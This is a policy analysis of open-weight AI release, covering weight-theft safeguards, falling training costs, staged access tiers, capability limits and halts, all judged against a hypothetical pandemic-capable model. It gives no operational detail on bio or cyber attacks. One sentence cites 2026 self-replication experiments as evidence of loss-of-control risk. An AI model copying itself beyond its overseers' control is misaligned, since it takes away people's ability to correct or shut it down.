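Developers can slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them. At 10 megabits per second, copying a file the size of Kimi K3's weights takes 13 days, which gives security staff more time to notice. The limit doesn't help much against someone who can carry out a disk or who already has permission to move the file.

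Criminal penalties could deter insiders. According to RANE, Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials were considering making the theft or leak of a Chinese company's model technology a national security offence. Such a law would do less to deter a foreign intelligence service.

### Falling training costs

Even perfectly guarded weights don't keep a capability scarce forever, because the cost of training a model to a fixed standard keeps falling. If the cost starts at *C* and falls by a factor of *k* each year, a group with a budget of *B* can afford it after

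years = log(*C* / *B*) / log(*k*)

For a model that costs $1 billion today, the formula gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in cost | Until $10 million is enough | Until $1 million is enough |
|---|---|---|
| By half | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| To a quarter | 3.3 years | 5 years |
| To a tenth | 2 years | 3 years |

Nobody knows which row will apply. AI that speeds up AI research could make costs fall faster, and distillation is a cheaper way to build a capable model for anyone with access to a stronger one. Chip controls and secrecy tend to slow the fall, secrecy because other groups benefit from a better training method only if they learn it or discover it themselves. Ending open release could therefore slow the fall a little, because published models often come with technical reports that explain how the developers built them.

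Lower costs also make the unilateralist's curse worse. If ten developers can build a dangerous model and each has a 1% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them publishes it. If fifty can build it, the chance rises to 39%, even if the newcomers are just as careful. Some of the newcomers may also work in countries that never agreed to any limit. So even if the US and Chinese governments could stop open release in 2027, they might not be able to a few years later, unless they also controlled who could train such a model.

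## Which arrangements could be stable

A policy on open weights can work for a year and then fail because a rival ignores it or a leak makes it pointless. An arrangement is stable if the main actors have no strong reason to abandon it, it survives shocks, and it keeps the yearly risk of catastrophe very low or falling. The main actors are the companies that build leading models, open or closed, and the American and Chinese governments. The most important shocks are a leak of weights, a much cheaper way to train models, and a sudden jump in what models can do.

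### Why a small constant risk isn't good enough

Even an arrangement that everybody likes can end in catastrophe if it carries a small risk of one every year. If that yearly risk is *p*, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of avoiding one for 10 years | For 100 years | For 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
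| Constant 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% at first, halving every ten years | 90% | 82% | 82% |

A constant risk of 1% a year leaves only about a 37% chance of getting through a century. If the risk starts at 1% a year and keeps halving, the chance is much higher, because the later decades together add very little risk.

A temporary arrangement can still be worthwhile. A 1% annual risk of catastrophe adds up to about 5% over five years, which may be acceptable if people use those years to build something safer.

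### One shock for every arrangement

Suppose a company finds in January that its new closed model can design a pandemic virus and guide a trained biologist through making it. By July, another developer has a model with the same ability and wants to publish the weights.

If 100,000 people could act on the model's advice, the chance that one of them would attempt an attack might be about 1% a year, as in the earlier example of rare attackers. Publishing the model would then put the world in the first row of the table above if every attempt succeeded, or in the second row if one in ten did.

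### Open models follow at a fixed distance

This arrangement is the closest to the situation in December 2026. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates the gap at about six months and predicts that it will last, which would give people time to use better closed models to prepare for each dangerous open one.

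Open models could continue to trail closed ones without any formal agreement. Closed developers keep most of the revenue, and open developers get users and attention. But the closed companies must earn enough from their lead to pay for the next model, and Dean Ball doubts they will. Truth on the Market replies that Ball's position is inconsistent, because if the frontier is much more valuable than the models behind it, customers will keep paying for it. That argument is convincing for a lead of six months but less so for a lead of a few weeks.

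The gap between open and closed models may not stay fixed. In September, Mozilla calculated from METR's data that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models, a lead of about 4.4 months. But the length of task that models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. They may well never fully catch up, since a developer that relies on distillation needs a stronger model to copy. A leak of a closed model's weights would close the gap immediately.

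In the virus case, the weights become public in July, and the yearly risk rises and stays elevated until slower defences are in place. The next dangerous ability may then raise the risk again.

Astral Codex Ten doubts that the arrangement will last long term and expects governments to end it in time. It argues that AI should make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that the first small attack would cause a panic and a ban. Özcan and colleagues also think a single misuse could end openness altogether.

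Attacks are so rare that none may happen during the interval, a danger Astral Codex Ten acknowledges. Going from twice as effective to about a thousand times as effective takes nine doublings, so the interval lasts three years if each doubling takes four months. If someone attempts an AI-assisted attack once every five years on average, there is a 55% chance of no attempt in that time, and so no warning. Astral Codex Ten replies that attempts will probably become more frequent as they become easier, and that hacking alone may alarm governments enough to act.

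The evidence from 2026 on hacking is mixed. In August, Axios reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated and rejected a ban on open weights, though a more destructive attack might change that decision.

### Each model opens when defences are ready

Under staged release, a developer widens access step by step and publishes the weights only if the evidence supports it. Thinking Machines describes steps like these:

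| Who gets access | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Selected defenders, through a monitored service | Finding and fixing weaknesses before attackers can |
| Vetted defenders, through hosted fine-tuning | Building tools that detect or block attacks |
| Vetted safety researchers, with access to the model's internals | Learning how safeguards fail and what the model can do at worst |
| The public, through a monitored service | Revealing common kinds of misuse |
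| Anyone, through published weights | Full freedom to run, study and change the model |

A developer may stop widening access to a model at any step. Thinking Machines believes hosted fine-tuning gives users most of the benefits of openness while letting the developer monitor them and withdraw access. The company sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in that step. It acknowledges that defenders need capable models to practise on, but also that every widening of access lets in more people who might misuse them.

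*Beyond the Binary* proposes a related system of tiers. Most models would stay open. If a model crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, researchers could apply for approval to download it, much as they do for medical data from UK Biobank. Others could work with it in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them access to the weights.

The sandbox is much safer than the download. If 500 laboratories each have a copy and a 0.1% yearly chance of leaking it, there is a 39% chance that at least one leaks its copy within a year.

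Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers can publish green models, should restrict or stage access to yellow ones, and should withhold red ones until they have evaluated them again. The zone depends partly on how well society can cope, so better DNA screening could move an unchanged model from red to yellow. Their list of risks leaves out loss of control, because they found no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. The self-replication experiments of 2026 are a reason to reconsider leaving it out.

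Nobody has a good way to tell when defences are ready. Thinking Machines lists this as an unsettled question, along with what evidence should justify each step and what should halt progress.

Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, present the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staging. But Z.ai set the length of its delay at the start, before anyone could know how quickly maintainers would fix their software, so the timing seems to have depended more on the calendar than on the state of the defences. During the delay, the company published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

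A better example is Z.ai's offer, reported by Axios, to use one of its models to scan open-source projects for flaws. This gives volunteer maintainers some of the benefit of a capable model without requiring anyone to publish the model.

A long wait before releasing a model's weights hurts an open-weight developer commercially. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, a model that matches the best closed model today will, after 18 months, handle tasks only about a tenth as long as the newest closed models can. The developer can sell access to the model during the wait, but rivals that release weights sooner will attract its users. Staged release is therefore fairly stable for software, where the wait may be a few months, but unstable for biology unless something makes rivals wait too.

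In the virus case, the second developer would keep its weights private, perhaps for ten years, until DNA screening, air filters and other broad defences were in place. Meanwhile, as training became cheaper, more developers would have to hold back their weights too, and if even one refused, the restraint of all the others would fail to prevent the harm. *Beyond the Binary* also says that some models may become too capable for any tier of access to be safe, which would leave most of the world without them.

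### States agree on a capability limit

Governments could forbid the publication of any model above a stated level of ability and leave weaker models alone. No current law does this, though the mandatory global testing that Anthropic supports comes close.

Such a limit would be much easier to keep for biology than for hacking. A government that let a company publish a model that could help someone cause a pandemic would endanger its own population and gain very little. But a country that is behind in AI may benefit from spreading capable hacking models, because they weaken the leader's commercial position and help the lagging country's own defenders.

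Brookings warns that American rules penalising open weights would give up leadership in open models to other countries. This is a strong objection to a limit in one country, but a much weaker one to a limit that applies in every country.

Governments would notice most violations at once, because a developer can't publish a model in secret. But the weights would already be out, so the limit has to prevent violations before publication, through tests and the threat of punishment. It would not stop a thief who posted the weights anonymously.

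Sudden jumps in capability are another problem. A limit based only on tests of base models would have missed the hacking skills that *GLM-5.3* gained from further training. Governments would have to set the limit some way below the level they fear and revise it as training methods improved. *Beyond the Binary* points to a possible template, the treaty organisation for chemical weapons, whose scientific board regularly reviews advances that could affect the treaty.

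Suppose the limit has a 5% chance of failing each year because someone steals a model, training gets cheaper or a government withdraws. It would then have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 0.6% chance of lasting a century, so it would be a good way to gain time but a poor permanent solution.

In the virus case, the limit would block the July release. The closed model could still be stolen or misused. Each year the limit held would give builders more time to install filters and DNA suppliers more time to extend their screening.

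### Everything opens and society relies on defences

Hardly anyone proposes this in full. Zuckerberg leans toward it when he argues for a balance of power, and Buterin's writing on defensive acceleration describes the protections such a world would need.

If every model were openly released, leaks would do no harm because there would be no secret weights to leak. Cheaper training would also matter less, since anyone could already download the best model. A sudden jump in ability would be harder to handle, because the defences already in place would have to withstand it without anyone having foreseen it. Air filters could protect against a new airborne virus in this way, but few other defences are so general.

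The leading developers would have the strongest reason to leave an arrangement in which everyone publishes their models. A company that kept its best model private could charge a high price for it and would gain an advantage over everyone using the public ones. Preventing this would probably take a law that forced companies to publish, and the companies would resist it.

The virus case shows how much the timing of a release matters. Suppose an attacker infects 100 people. If cleaner air and other measures hold the average number of new infections per case to 0.75, the outbreak ends after about 400 cases. If each case instead causes three more, the tenth round of infections alone adds about 5.9 million cases. Releasing every model openly in 2027 would be reckless, but it could be fairly safe after a country has made these changes to its buildings.

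### Frontier development halts

danielms, who argued that the leading laboratories are the immediate danger, wants governments to stop frontier development. A milder idea has more visible support. Willison (2026) reports that *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July, carried the signatures of 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter asks for an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development, which is a long way from asking for a halt.

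The main attraction of a halt is that the yearly risk would fall once open models had caught up with the frontier. No new abilities would appear after that, so defenders could steadily reduce the risk by working through a fixed set of dangers.

But governments and companies would be strongly tempted to cheat, because one that secretly resumed could soon have the most capable AI in the world, and each would suspect the others of doing so. Inspectors could look for very large data centres, but they would have more trouble detecting improvements to existing models. For example, a ban on large new training runs would not have prevented GLM-5.3's gains in hacking. Better training methods would also make it possible to train dangerous models in smaller data centres that inspectors might miss.

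If the halt began before January, nobody would build the virus model. If it began in February, the closed model would already exist and the open one would be five months away, so governments would have to stop the second developer as well as the first. A halt that exempted open-weight developers could leave AI development stopped just after the dangerous ability had become public.

### The money for open frontier models runs out

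Companies might stop openly releasing frontier models even if no one forbids it. Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* predicts that, as training costs rise, more companies will publish small, specialised models while fewer publish models near the frontier. It also predicts that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai will show signs of financial trouble if they keep their present strategy. Nvidia might also pull back from open releases, for instance if its open models began to compete with its largest customers.

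So far the evidence is mostly against this. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) gives an example of how a chip shortage can make publication attractive. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it couldn't serve them all.

American companies have also returned to releasing open-weight models. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark Open and the start-up Reflection's first model, Beam, cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models roughly in half in October. Amazon's Ergo followed in December. These releases make the prediction risky to rely on, though they don't refute it, because it concerns the next several years.

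Even if the prediction comes true, it offers little safety by itself. Companies would stop publishing models when it became unprofitable, which might be well after the models became dangerous. A rich government could pay for open models for its own reasons, and a cheaper training method could make them profitable again. Smaller open models would also keep improving, so open models would probably lag further behind closed ones but still advance. In the virus case, if an open model matched the closed one within six months, somebody would still have paid to develop it.

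Interconnects argues that the only lasting way to fund open models near the frontier is a consortium of many companies that share the cost. If 50 members split a $2 billion training bill, each would pay $40 million. Interconnects acknowledges that such a project seems likely to fail, because training a leading model requires focusing on one set of needs, which committees rarely do. But a consortium could also improve safety, a benefit the essay doesn't discuss, because its members would have to decide together whether to publish a model, and one overconfident company couldn't decide for everyone.

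### Nuclear weapons and software flaws as precedents

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is part of the reason. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they let inspectors check. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will pursue disarmament.

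This is encouraging for a capability limit because it shows that rivals can cooperate for decades against a shared danger. It also suggests that countries without leading AI companies would want something in return for giving up the most capable open models, such as guaranteed access to closed ones.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because AI models can be copied. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, but this didn't give a bomb to anyone else. A country that published a dangerous model would make it available to the whole world, at almost no cost per copy. The model card for GLM-5.3 showed about 410,000 downloads in one month.

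Inspectors can track uranium and plutonium because they are scarce and difficult to make. A model's weights are more like a bomb's design, which is easy to copy once it is out. The closest thing to uranium in AI is the large number of advanced chips needed to train a leading model. The nuclear precedent therefore supports controls on training more than controls on copying weights.

Thinking Machines prefers a comparison with software flaws. A researcher who finds one usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details later. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days. The deadline matters because companies have often neglected private reports that came without one. A known release date for a model's weights could put similar pressure on defenders. However, defenders may not be ready by that date, and if the developer is willing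 to wait until they are, they have less reason to hurry.

Events in 2017 showed that a private head start on fixing a flaw protects only those who install the fix. Microsoft issued a fix for a serious Windows flaw in March. In April a group called the Shadow Brokers published a tool for exploiting the flaw, apparently stolen from the US National Security Agency. In May the WannaCry worm used the flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The fix had been available for two months, and people who had installed it were safe from that attack.

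A published flaw also becomes less dangerous as people install the fix, but a published model can keep finding new flaws. There may be no fix to send out for a new virus. So the custom is a fairly good guide to releasing models that are good at hacking, but a poor one for models that are good at biology.

### Combining the arrangements

None of the six arrangements passes all three tests.

| Arrangement | Reason for main actors to leave | Effect of a leak, cheaper training or a sudden jump | Yearly risk | Virus model matched within six months |
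|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance | Weak until a disaster | The gap shrinks or disappears | Rises with each dangerous ability until defences catch up | Weights public in July, before defences are ready |
| Release when defences are ready | Weak for short waits, strong for long ones | A leak or one new developer can defeat it | Falls if every developer complies | Weights private for years, unless one developer refuses |
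| Capability limit | Weak for biology, strong for hacking | It probably fails eventually | Low while the limit holds | Release blocked, and defenders gain time |
| Everything open | Strong for leading developers | Leaks are harmless, but jumps are dangerous | High at first, low once broad defences exist | Contained with such defences, disastrous without them |
| Halt | Very strong | Cheaper training makes cheating easier | Falls as defenders catch up | Prevented only if the halt comes early or covers open developers |
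| Money runs out | Strong for a rich sponsor | Cheaper training can reverse it | Depends on costs, not danger | Somebody has paid, so the arrangement has already failed |

Some of these arrangements are much stronger together. The main weakness of staged release is that a developer can refuse to wait, and a capability limit would address that. Staged release would make the limit easier to accept, because a model above it wouldn't have to stay closed forever. The zones proposed by Tse and colleagues already combine the two, but they are voluntary guidance, so developers can ignore them.

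The defences that would make it safe to release every model openly would also allow governments to raise the limit. A limit could therefore lead gradually to a much more open world, perhaps first for hacking and years later for biology. Opening everything first and setting a limit later doesn't work, because no one can recall models that people have already downloaded.

The speed of the defensive work matters as much as the strength of the limit. If governments finished the defences in five years instead of ten, the chance that the limit lasts long enough would rise from 60% to 77%. Slowing frontier development, even without halting it, would also help because fewer new dangers would appear before the defences were ready.

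The fixed distance will probably turn into a limit too if Astral Codex Ten is right about how governments react to a disaster. But a limit written in a panic might be too broad, and the model involved in the disaster would still be in circulation. Governments could instead agree on the limit beforehand and have it take effect when a model reaches a specified test result. The problem of paying for open models might make this easier, because if a consortium funded them, governments would have to deal with one publisher instead of ten.
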